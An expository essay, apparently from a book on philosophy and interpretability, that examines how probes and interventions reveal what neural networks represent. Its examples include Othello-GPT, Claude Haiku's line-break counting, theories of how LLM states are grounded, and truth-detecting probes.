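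Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity. Suppose a large probe gets 97% of parts of speech right and 92% of the random labels, while a smaller one gets 96% and 71%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but the smaller one has a selectivity of 25 points rather than 5, so its result is much better evidence about the network.

Their own experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from ELMo's second layer as from an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Accuracy alone therefore gave little evidence that ELMo had learned anything about parts of speech. But the probes on the untrained network were far less selective, which suggests that they relied more on recognising individual words. This shortcut works quite well because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs.

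*Beyond Decodability*, a later paper by Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), tried to deal with such shortcuts directly. They probed a speech model and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that this does not mean the speaker's identity influences the activations more, since the two scores are not on a common scale. So they reversed the procedure. They predicted the activations from a list of known features and measured how much worse the prediction became when they left one out. This test counts grammar only if it improves the prediction when the identity of the words is already on the list, and it did. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still correlational.

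*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) raised a different problem, that a network may encode a property its task never requires. In a recent experiment at Apple, described in *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed pictures of simple objects to three models that answer questions about images. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere in the picture. Linear probes on the activations behind the answer could identify the sphere's material, its size and the number of other objects almost perfectly. The models' scores for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the team had added to the picture. The rest of the information in the activations had played little or no part in choosing between the two words. It might still be useful to the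 model, since the next question could be about the sphere's material.

The most basic control is to probe a network that has learned nothing. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, used this control in a study of networks that learned one step of a calculation, which halves n if it is even and otherwise gives 3n + 1. An encoder processed the digits of n, and a decoder wrote the digits of the answer.

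In base 8, some properties of n are easy to read from its digits. The remainder after dividing by 16, for example, depends only on the last digit and on whether the one before it is odd. The first digit of the answer is harder to read from the digits of n because of carrying. In base 8, 169 is written 251 and gives the answer 774, while 171 is written 253 and gives 1002, so changing only the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the answer from 7 to 1.

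| What the probe reads | Remainder after dividing n by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits themselves | 100% | 60.7% |
| An untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| The encoder after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 93.9% |
| The encoder after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 99.5% |

Perfect decoding of the remainder is not evidence about the effect of training, because the remainder was already in the input and the untrained encoder preserved it. Even an improvement over the input may not come from training, since a random network mixes the digits in many ways and some of the mixtures happen to make the first digit of the answer easier to read. Someone who compared the fully trained encoder only with the raw digits would credit training with a gain of 39 percentage points, although the untrained encoder already accounts for 25 of them.

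The third row gives a different reason for caution, because the information was available long before the network could do its task. The first digit was 93.9% decodable after 2,000 steps, but the network didn't generalise to new numbers until around step 44,000.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also froze a trained encoder and trained a new decoder on it, using only 1,000 numbers. The new decoder reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% for a decoder trained on a frozen, untrained encoder. With 50,000 numbers, both did very well. Training the encoder had therefore put the information in a form that a decoder could learn to use from few examples. To find out what information a network uses, however, researchers have to change its activations.

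### Three ways to intervene

Researchers can delete a property, edit it, or swap activity between inputs. The first two methods rely on the finding that many properties vary along a direction in the space of possible activations. Let v be such a direction, with length 1. To delete the property, researchers remove the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

To edit it, they add some amount c of the direction instead:

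h′ = h + cv

If a network uses information about parts of speech, deleting that information should make its grammar worse. Yetman adds that if the deletion only made the network worse at telling dogs from horses, the activations would not have the role in grammar inferred from the probe.

Researchers can swap activity between runs without first finding a direction. Suppose a network computes (3 + 4) + 2, and researchers suspect that some group of units stores the intermediate result, 7. They run the network on (1 + 1) + 5, copy the activity of those units, and put it into the first run. If the units store the intermediate result, the network should now add the 2 from 1 + 1 to the final 2 of the first problem and answer 4, which is wrong for both problems.

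Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests to explain what different kinds of evidence support. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusals. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals for the prompts tested. It may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may disappear with new prompts. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a probe was accurate but pushing the activations in the probe's direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

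### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours, and a disc may have changed colour many times.

In 2023, as Yetman reports, Li and colleagues trained a language model on millions of Othello transcripts, which listed moves such as A4, E6, B3 but gave no information about the rules or the board. Given the beginning of a game, the best version of the model continued it with a legal move 99.99% of the time. To check whether the model had memorised the games, the team trained it again on a set that lacked a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on games of every kind. It made legal moves 99.98% of the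 time, which it could not have done by relying on a list of memorised games.

A network could play well without keeping track of the board, just as a driver could find an unfamiliar school without a map by trying every street. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Only non-linear probes succeeded, so the probes may have computed much of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network.

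Later that year, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe could now read the board, so the information had been there in a simple form. The old labels had failed because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't change sign depending on whose turn it is.

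Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the activations at each layer to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even though the list of moves it had received still matched the original. The decoded board state therefore helped produce the predicted moves.

The network did not always use the state of the board to choose its move. Near the end of a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can do well without knowing the colours. Nanda and colleagues found that, as a game goes on, the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. The board state is still present in the later layers, but it is computed too late to influence that move. A network that uses a piece of information at one point in a task can therefore carry it without using it at another.

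### How a language model counts characters

The Othello network was small and played one game. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Much of the text that such models learn from, including source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To predict such text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. But the model receives each token as a code number that doesn't show how many characters the token contains, and nothing marks where a line has to end.

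In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the last one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would make the line 51 characters long, so the model has to predict a line break. If the element were tin, the word would fit.

A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. Although the probe was linear, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that lay mostly within six dimensions. Bending through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct in much less space than a straight line, which would need an enormous range of values to separate 150 counts. The team could also describe the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.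 They compare these features to place cells in animals' brains.

The model builds the count with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Together, these heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the end of the line is near, each most strongly at a different distance from it. Together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left, which later layers combine with the length of the likely next word.

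Gurnee and colleagues tested the count in two ways. They deleted the six dimensions, which made the model considerably worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminium example. Writing μ₄₂ for the average activations at a count of 42 and μ_c for the average at some other count c, they computed

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

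With the words on the page unchanged, altering the six dimensions in this way was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Like the rings in a trunk, Haiku's count builds up as something grows, and an outsider can read it with good accuracy. But nothing in a tree depends on the number of its rings, while altering Haiku's count can make the model put a word where it doesn't fit.

The count can also go wrong without any editing of the activations. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" act as a separator, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. The team then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had only a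 moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. In general, the more a pair diverted the heads' attention, the more it changed the prediction.

In February 2026, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reported similar curves in several openly available models with up to nine billion parameters. T-Tech used probes but didn't intervene, so it couldn't test whether the models use the information that the probes found. A probe for position in the line accounted for 74% of the variation in Pythia-160m and 72% in the larger Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicted only 36% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for the larger one. Pythia-160m carries nearly all the position information it needs, but either uses it much less well than the larger model or lacks something else that the task requires.

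### Harding's test and Yetman's

Philosophers have begun to turn these methods into explicit tests for representation. Yetman sets out three criteria that Harding (2023) proposes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For a pattern of activations to represent a property when a system performs a task, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

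Probes test the first criterion, and interventions test the second. Because the same activations may carry several kinds of information, Harding also requires, as a control, that an edit targeting one property leave probes for other properties working as before. If an edit to the character count also disturbed information about the text's topic, a change in behaviour might be due to the topic.

Haiku's count meets the first two criteria well. The probe shows that the information is present, and replacing the count changes where the model breaks lines. The team didn't run Harding's control in full, but the deletion hardly affected other predictions, so the six dimensions probably contain little else that the model needs.

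The third criterion is more difficult. The natural reading is that "@@" makes the model misjudge its position, but a critic could say that the state correctly represents the number of characters since the last line break or "@@". Neither a probe nor an edit can solve this disjunction problem, but the task can help. In ordinary prose, a count is useful for breaking lines only if it starts at the last line break, and this explains the model's success there. On Shea's theory, the state would therefore represent the number of characters since the last line break, and the count in the aluminium example would be wrong. The tree's rings meet only the first of Harding's criteria.

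Yetman's four conditions are information, exploitability, behaviour and role. They are met when a state carries information that the system can use and helps to produce robust behaviour. He presents the conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. The count seems to meet all four. Haiku adapts to every line width the team tried, from 15 to 150 characters, which is good evidence that its behaviour is robust.

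He leaves out misrepresentation because he doesn't think accuracy and success are linked closely enough. A map of Toronto on which only the motorways are correct will still serve a driver who uses only motorways. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. He argues that if a network represents something, this should help explain what the network does across a range of tasks.

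Harding's and Yetman's accounts can lead to different conclusions about the Othello network. If the task is to choose a move near the end of a game, the network's internal board state fails Harding's second criterion whenever the network chooses the move before computing that state. On Yetman's account, the same kind of state can still count as a representation because it supports the network's play in general. Harding's account is better for explaining a single output, and Yetman's is better for describing what a network can do.

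Like the signal in MT, a count of 42 in Haiku has no fixed effect. It leads to a line break when the lines are 50 characters wide and the next word is "aluminum", but Haiku writes the next word on the same line if the lines are wider or the word is "tin". This variation counts against a reply Ramsey could make, that the count is only a relay.

### What interventions can miss

As with LIP, an edit that changes nothing may only mean that the network has a backup. But with a network, Yetman points out, researchers can repeat the run exactly and test each possible cause in turn.

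Edits can also push a network into states it would never enter by itself. Yetman describes a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature in another Anthropic model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model wrote about the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even wrote that it was the bridge. The feature clearly has some influence on what the model writes, but it is less clear that the experiment shows its normal role, since ordinary text probably never produces such a value. Setting activations to zero carries a similar risk. Zero may also be an unusual state, and the network may perform badly only because later layers have never received it. Replacing Haiku's count was safer in this respect because the team inserted averages from real text, but the other activations still came from a line with 42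 characters, and the combination may never occur naturally.

Another problem is how to map a network's activity onto an algorithm. In the swapping example, researchers have to decide which activity corresponds to the intermediate result. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without restrictions on this mapping, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm, because the mapping itself can perform the computation. If the activations still contain the numbers 3 and 4, a sufficiently complicated mapping can add them, making it look as if the network had stored 7. It can also carry out a "swap" by rewriting the activations into whatever produces the required answer, so a successful match is then weak evidence that the network itself uses the algorithm.

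Requiring the mapping to be linear rules out most of this, for the same reason that small probes are better than large ones. But it assumes that networks store what matters in a linear form. Haiku's count gives mild reason to doubt that assumption. A single straight line would have missed most of the count's structure, although a linear method was enough to find the six dimensions that contain the curve. Researchers therefore need independent reason to think that later layers could read a state the way their mapping does.

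There may also be no single correct match. Researchers often use a second network to break activations down into features, and their choice of settings determines whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is a problem only if a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. Similarly, ten features and one curve can both be good descriptions of Haiku's count. This pluralism is reasonable as long as each description has to pass the same causal tests, but it doesn't make Sutter's unrestricted mappings acceptable.

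### Whether models converge on one picture of reality

Some researchers draw much larger conclusions from similarities between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that, as AI models grow and improve, they come to represent the world in the same way because there is only one world to represent. Landau and Keren explain how they measured this. Individual activations in two models can't be compared directly, so the method compares patterns of similarity. For any two inputs x and y, let K₁(x, y) be how similar the first model's activations are for those inputs, and K₂(x, y) the same for the second model. The models align if, across many pairs,

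K₁(x, y) ≈ K₂(x, y)

For example, both might treat a cat and a dog as similar and a cat and a lorry as very different. Huh and colleagues found that this alignment increased with the models' size and ability, even between models with different designs and between text models and image models.

In 2026, Gröger and colleagues challenged the measurement. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's team proved that larger models have more chances to match by accident, so some of the increase would appear even if nothing were converging. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. A more modest, local kind of similarity survived, and they called their alternative "Aristotelian". Much like the untrained encoder used to check a probe, the correction shows how high the score would be without the thing the score is supposed to detect.

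Landau and Keren's own objection would apply even if the original measurements had been right. Alignment shows that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what any of their states is about. If a state in one model has an exact counterpart in another, the disjunction problem arises for both states. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar and useful structures.

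Crossdating works because the same weather gives neighbouring trees matching sequences of rings. These sequences are excellent evidence of what the weather was like, but none of the trees uses its sequence as a record. Similarly, agreement between models can be good evidence that something common shaped them, whether the world itself or the overlap in what people have written and photographed, without showing that any model uses the shared structure.

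Huh and colleagues could answer that models, unlike trees, were trained to perform tasks, so a structure that recurs in the better ones is probably useful. This is plausible, but the arithmetic networks show that useful-looking structure can exist before any training. Landau and Keren recommend asking what the activations do in particular tasks instead of comparing them in the abstract. Testing the hypothesis this way would mean finding the shared structure in several models, editing it in each, and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

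## What a language model's internal states are about

The count inside Haiku is about the text in front of the model. In models that have received only text, researchers also find states that seem to be about things outside any text, such as cities, colours and dates. Editing such a state can show that the model uses it, but the state may covary at once with the facts, with the sentences people write about them and with what people believe.

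Suppose a model has an internal state, F, that is high after the names of French cities and low after the names of others. It is high after "Lyon" and low after "Turin", and editing it changes which country the model names. A high F after "Lyon" could mean that Lyon is in France, that text usually links the name with France, or that people believe Lyon is in France. For Lyon all of these are true, but in stranger cases they come apart:

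| F is high, and | "The city is in France" | "Text links the name with France" | "People believe the city is in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty moved Strasbourg to Germany this morning, and almost nobody has heard | False | True | True |
| A popular joke puts Geneva in France, though nobody believes it | False | True | False |
| The few web pages about a small French town wrongly put it in Belgium, though people who know the town know better | True | False | True |

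Most theories of representation that allow for error appeal to something the system is supposed to achieve. A language model has no evolutionary past, so the obvious place to look for its goals is its training.

### The argument that training reaches the world

Doubts that symbols can get their meaning from other symbols alone are older than language models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each string of symbols leads to more symbols. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering them itself. The octopus can reply sensibly about coconuts without ever connecting the word to a coconut.

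In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate the worry for neural networks, whose lists of activations seem to lead only to other lists of activations. Linking a model's words to pictures or to a database doesn't solve the problem, because it only connects some representations with others. The model needs "referential grounding", which is whatever ties a representation to the thing it is about. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions.

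The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model learns from what people write in much the same way. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty in the fact that people often mention things that are absent, past or fictional. This matters less for F, because the way people write about Lyon depends on which country it is in even when they are somewhere else.

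The function is harder to establish. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then usually have people compare pairs of answers, and tune the model to make it more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example, the judges rank answers only by how true they are. States that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the world. On this argument, F's function is to track which cities are in France, so a high F after "Turin" is false. F keeps this content even if the model makes occasional mistakes about cities.

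Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd for content to depend on such a marginal procedure, when the procedure isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since replied that impressive output and content are separate matters, since simple animals can have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without such states.

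That seems right, but F may have existed before the tuning began. Feedback can give an existing state a job, as with state C in Dretske's rat, but only if the feedback involves that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the tuning emphasised accuracy. If the judges never compared answers that depended on where cities are, it is unclear what job the tuning could have given F.

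They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways of writing about the facts than facts, so a model can store less by keeping track of the facts. Suppose a model must handle 300 French cities and 50 kinds of sentence that depend on the country, such as sentences about currency, police or elections. Learning each combination separately would take 15,000 associations. With F, the model needs only 300 links from names to F and 50 from F to kinds of sentence, so training for efficient prediction should favour F.

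Their main evidence is the Othello network, and they admit that a game with fixed rules is a special case. The evidence is also weaker because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so the text can't misstate the board the way that writing about cities can misstate where the cities are.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a few worked examples in a prompt might also give a model a task about the world for the length of a conversation. In one experiment they cite, the examples paired colour words with numerical colour values. But the prompt doesn't reward or correct the model's own answers, so on theories that base functions on past success, it is hard to see what has been selected.

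Basing content on training brings back the Swampman problem. Suppose one model goes through pre-training and tuning, and another goes through only pre-training but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that any state that gets its content from the tuning would lack that content in the second model. F could therefore be about Lyon in one model but not the other, even though both would answer every question identically.

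### What the feedback responds to

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

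The joke about Geneva shows why pre-training might have this result. Say that 60% of the sentences in the training text that begin "Geneva is in" continue with "France" and 40% with "Switzerland". Pre-training reduces the average of

−log₂ q

where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "France" 60% and "Switzerland" 40% has an average loss of 0.97 bits on these sentences. A model that gives "Switzerland" 99% and "France" 1% has an average loss of 3.99 bits. Training will therefore push the model's answer away from the truth and towards the text. Williams makes the same point in general terms: if the likeliest continuation is false, nothing in pre-training selects against it.

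Human ratings help, but people can only reward what they believe. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers about cities and prefer the false answer in 50. If these errors are random, no model can predict them, so a model that tracks the facts will agree with the judges 950 times, which is as well as any model can do. But if all 50 concern a Belgian town that everyone thinks is French, a model that tracks the judges' beliefs will agree with them every time, while one that tracks the facts will still agree only 950 times. Tuning therefore favours mistakes that people share. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise concludes that language models can get at truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

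The facts affect people's beliefs, which affect the ratings, and the two sides choose different links in this chain, as in the dispute about the frog. If success means a good rating, Shea's test favours the judges' beliefs, since the facts affect the rating only through them. Millikan would ask what the consumer needs. A traveller who asks the model where Lyon is needs the answer to be correct, whatever anyone believes. But the traveller's needs can give F a function only if they affect which states survive, and during tuning the judges decide that.

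One objection to the belief reading is that it seems to apply to children too. A teacher marks a pupil's answers according to the teacher's own beliefs, but nobody thinks that a pupil who learns this way that Lyon is in France has learned a fact about the teacher. So a state isn't about other people's beliefs just because it was learned through them. But the pupil also has other dealings with places, and could one day take a train to Lyon. A model trained only on text depends on people for everything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call a substantial difference from the biological case.

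Another reply is that developers want true answers and may tell the judges to check the facts. Shea allows that deliberate design can give a system a task, so F could get its content about the world this way. But this reply relies on the developers' intentions, just as an earlier reply to Fodor relied on what a teacher meant to teach. A more convincing reply is that when judges look a town up on a map, their ratings depend less on common opinion and more on where the town is.

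Even if the model's internal states are about people's beliefs rather than the world, its answers can be useful, because common opinion about where cities are is usually correct. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things without having states that are directed at the world.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models like the models that scientists build, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed. This may well be true, but it concerns what the model as a whole represents to the people who build and use it, much as tree rings represent a tree's age to a dendrochronologist. It doesn't tell us what F represents within the network.

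### A map of France inside the model

F might also get its content by belonging to a larger structure that matches the world. Williams reviews several such matches. In some models, words for similar colours produce similar activations, and linear probes can recover a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces.

The relations between a model's internal states could match a map as a side effect of matching the text. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a structure that matched the text would also partly match the map. Williams therefore requires that later processing be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, and that the model's success depend on how well those relations match the world.

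There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that certain models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. This vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding the same vector in other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes closest to testing F. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations away from the values that matched the city's real position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams cautions that these models had only been pre-trained, so they should be judged on whether they gave likely continuations, not true answers. Williams also points out that the team didn't test whether a structure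 based on the text would explain the results better.

He proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the facts or which words occur together, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Performance would mean predicting likely words for a pre-trained model, and giving true answers for a model tuned on human ratings.

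A pre-trained model could still use the real facts. Williams points out that a model might predict what someone with poor geography will write by starting from the correct answer and adjusting it. Suppose the training text contains both atlases and jokes about Geneva. An efficient model might keep F low for Geneva in both, and use other states to predict what a particular writer will say. If F stayed low while the model wrote "France", F could hardly be about what the text was going to say, though it could still be about what informed people believe.

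This possibility shows why the goal of a whole system doesn't determine what each of its states is about. The goal of Shea's robot is to reach a power source, but its register r represents the robot's own position. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that predicting tokens is all a model does just because it was trained to predict them.

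### How far the general theories help

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from leading theories of representation. They argue that the models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models produce, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open exactly what in the world the models represent.

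For F, most of these conditions fit all three readings. F carries information about cities, text and beliefs, and an edit to F has the same effects whichever of them it is about. The model can use a high F to predict that people in Lyon pay in euros, but this step works equally well if F is about how people write. A map of France also resembles the geography of the text. Selection should decide between the readings, but Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with their critics about it. The survey makes a good case that something in the model is a representation, but a weaker case that it represents the world.

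Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic doubt about whether current theories can explain how anything starts to represent at all. Wu distinguishes natural information, such as the information tree rings carry about age, from statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and argues that representation requires more than either. For Wu, a state represents only if it is directed at something, later processing responds to what it is about and not just to its position in a statistical space, and a mismatch counts as a failure for the system itself, not only for an observer.

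According to Wu, the main theories all assume at some point that the system is already organised to represent things. Dretske's learning period, for example, requires a system in which an indicator can come to control behaviour. The rat is such a system, but all it needs is connections that rewards can strengthen, and these need not represent anything. The objection is therefore weaker against Dretske than Wu suggests.

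Wu's requirement about failure is harder for F to meet. During training, a separate program measures the model's errors and adjusts its weights. That program no longer runs after training, so a false F may then have no consequences inside the model unless later text conflicts with it.

Cojocariu (2026) objects even more broadly in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that language can produce only concepts about grounding, so adding referential grounding to the list yields another description, not a connection with the world. But a theory of digestion is also only a description, and it can still be true of stomachs. The question is whether the relation that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe exists between F and Lyon.

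### Error as bad prediction

Researchers face the problem of error whenever they label a network's internal state. Suppose they label F "France" and then find that it is low after "Cayenne". Cayenne is the capital of French Guiana, which is in South America but legally part of France. Either F misrepresents Cayenne, or the label is wrong and F means "European France".

According to teleosemantics, what F represents depends on what training selected F to do. But F may have no function of its own, because training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could do well even if each part responded to an odd mixture of things, as long as the parts' combined effect on the output was right.

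Another approach defines error by bad predictions instead of failed functions. If a low F leads the model to predict that Cayenne has a foreign currency and its own president, the model has made a mistake about Cayenne. If the model instead predicts euros, French elections and tropical weather, F is better read as "European France", and there is no mistake. This test doesn't depend on the model's history, so it gives the same answer for two identical networks. It also allows for mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as taking a comet for a star.

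This is very useful for choosing between labels, but it has problems as an account of what error is. F could be correctly high after "Lyon" while a later layer wrongly links France with its old currency, the franc. The prediction would then be bad because of an error in the later layer, not in F. F could also be wrongly high after "Namur", a French-speaking city in Belgium, and lead the model to predict euros and French speakers, both correctly. A defender could answer the Namur case by including every prediction that F would support, since some would concern the French president and be false, but this doesn't solve the Lyon case.

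A language model trained only on text predicts text, so for such a model this approach seems to favour the reading on which F is about text. On the morning of the secret treaty, a high F after "Strasbourg" would lead to excellent predictions, and it would start to fail only when the newspapers reported the change. The approach also still relies partly on functions. A list of numbers that gives "France" 90% counts as a prediction of the next word only because training or use has given it that function.

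### Training on consequences

Feedback can come from the results of a robot's actions rather than from anyone's opinion. In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models that train on images, language, the state of the robot's body and records of its actions. Some internal states in these models persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result. A body would not be enough without this kind of feedback. In an older system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions down into steps for a robot, but nobody retrained the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new content from the robot.

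Suppose a model containing F books train tickets and is rewarded in training only when the traveller reaches a city in the country they asked for. If everyone thinks a Belgian town is French, a judge would approve a ticket there for a traveller who asked for France, but the model would get no reward because the town is in Belgium. The city's location explains success in this training, so by Shea's test F is about where the city is, and a high F after the Belgian town's name is false. If the model's only feedback had been the judges' unchecked opinions, the same test would make F about what people believe, and the same high F would be true. For a model that has only been through pre-training, the best reading depends on the sort of experiment Williams proposes.

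Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because its training is so unlike a human life. F might track some blend of being governed from Paris, speaking French and appearing in the same articles as other French cities, because that blend helped with prediction or reward. English has no word for this blend, so a high F after "Geneva" might be accurate, and we would be wrong to translate it as "France".

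## Mistakes in attributing beliefs and knowledge to machines

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers were giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. In a summary that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine explains that such names describe what a programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. McDermott thought the programmers themselves were the most likely to be misled.

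*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues that the habit has survived and now extends to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. According to the paper, this shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously affect how even experts see their own systems. A simple precaution is to use an arbitrary name instead. Suppose researchers find a state that is high for most true sentences in their data. If they call it "state 41" rather than "truth", it is easier to see that they have only shown that the state correlates with the labels "true" and "false" in one collection of sentences.

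The word "representation" can mislead in the same way. Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, objects to defining cognition as the processing of representations. If a model must contain representations to count as a model of cognition, its makers have a motive to find some. He thinks this is why people describe the units in many neural networks as representations when the units only pass activity from input to output. He complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If every intermediate step counts as a representation, no experiment could find a network that works without them, so evidence could no longer refute the theory.

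Yetman agrees that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" too loosely for it to identify anything useful. Williams and colleagues suspect that researchers chose the word because they assume the activity has the function of encoding something. If so, researchers who use the word loosely are suggesting a claim that nobody has tested.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify sentences as true or false using the activations they produced in a language model. Their 6,084 sentences covered six topics, such as animals, cities and companies, and included falsehoods like "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probes did well on the new topics, so they seemed to detect a general signal of truth, and perhaps what the model believed.

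Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, with similar success. They then negated some of the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover probes on three late layers of the model:

| Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
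| Original sentences | 81–83% correct | 72–77% correct |
| Negated sentences, with no negated sentences in the training data | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training on the original versions and on negated sentences from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, and would score only about 18% on the negated facts. The probes scored roughly 40%, so they reacted to negation, but not as a signal of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. They compared this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by detecting grass or sand.

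A second method needs no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes on pairs of sentences, one the negation of the other. If p⁺ is the probability of truth that the probe gives to the plain sentence and p⁻ the probability it gives to the negated one, training reduces the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues' probes often reached accuracies above 80%, and on average they were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could register a sentence as true while its output labelled it false.

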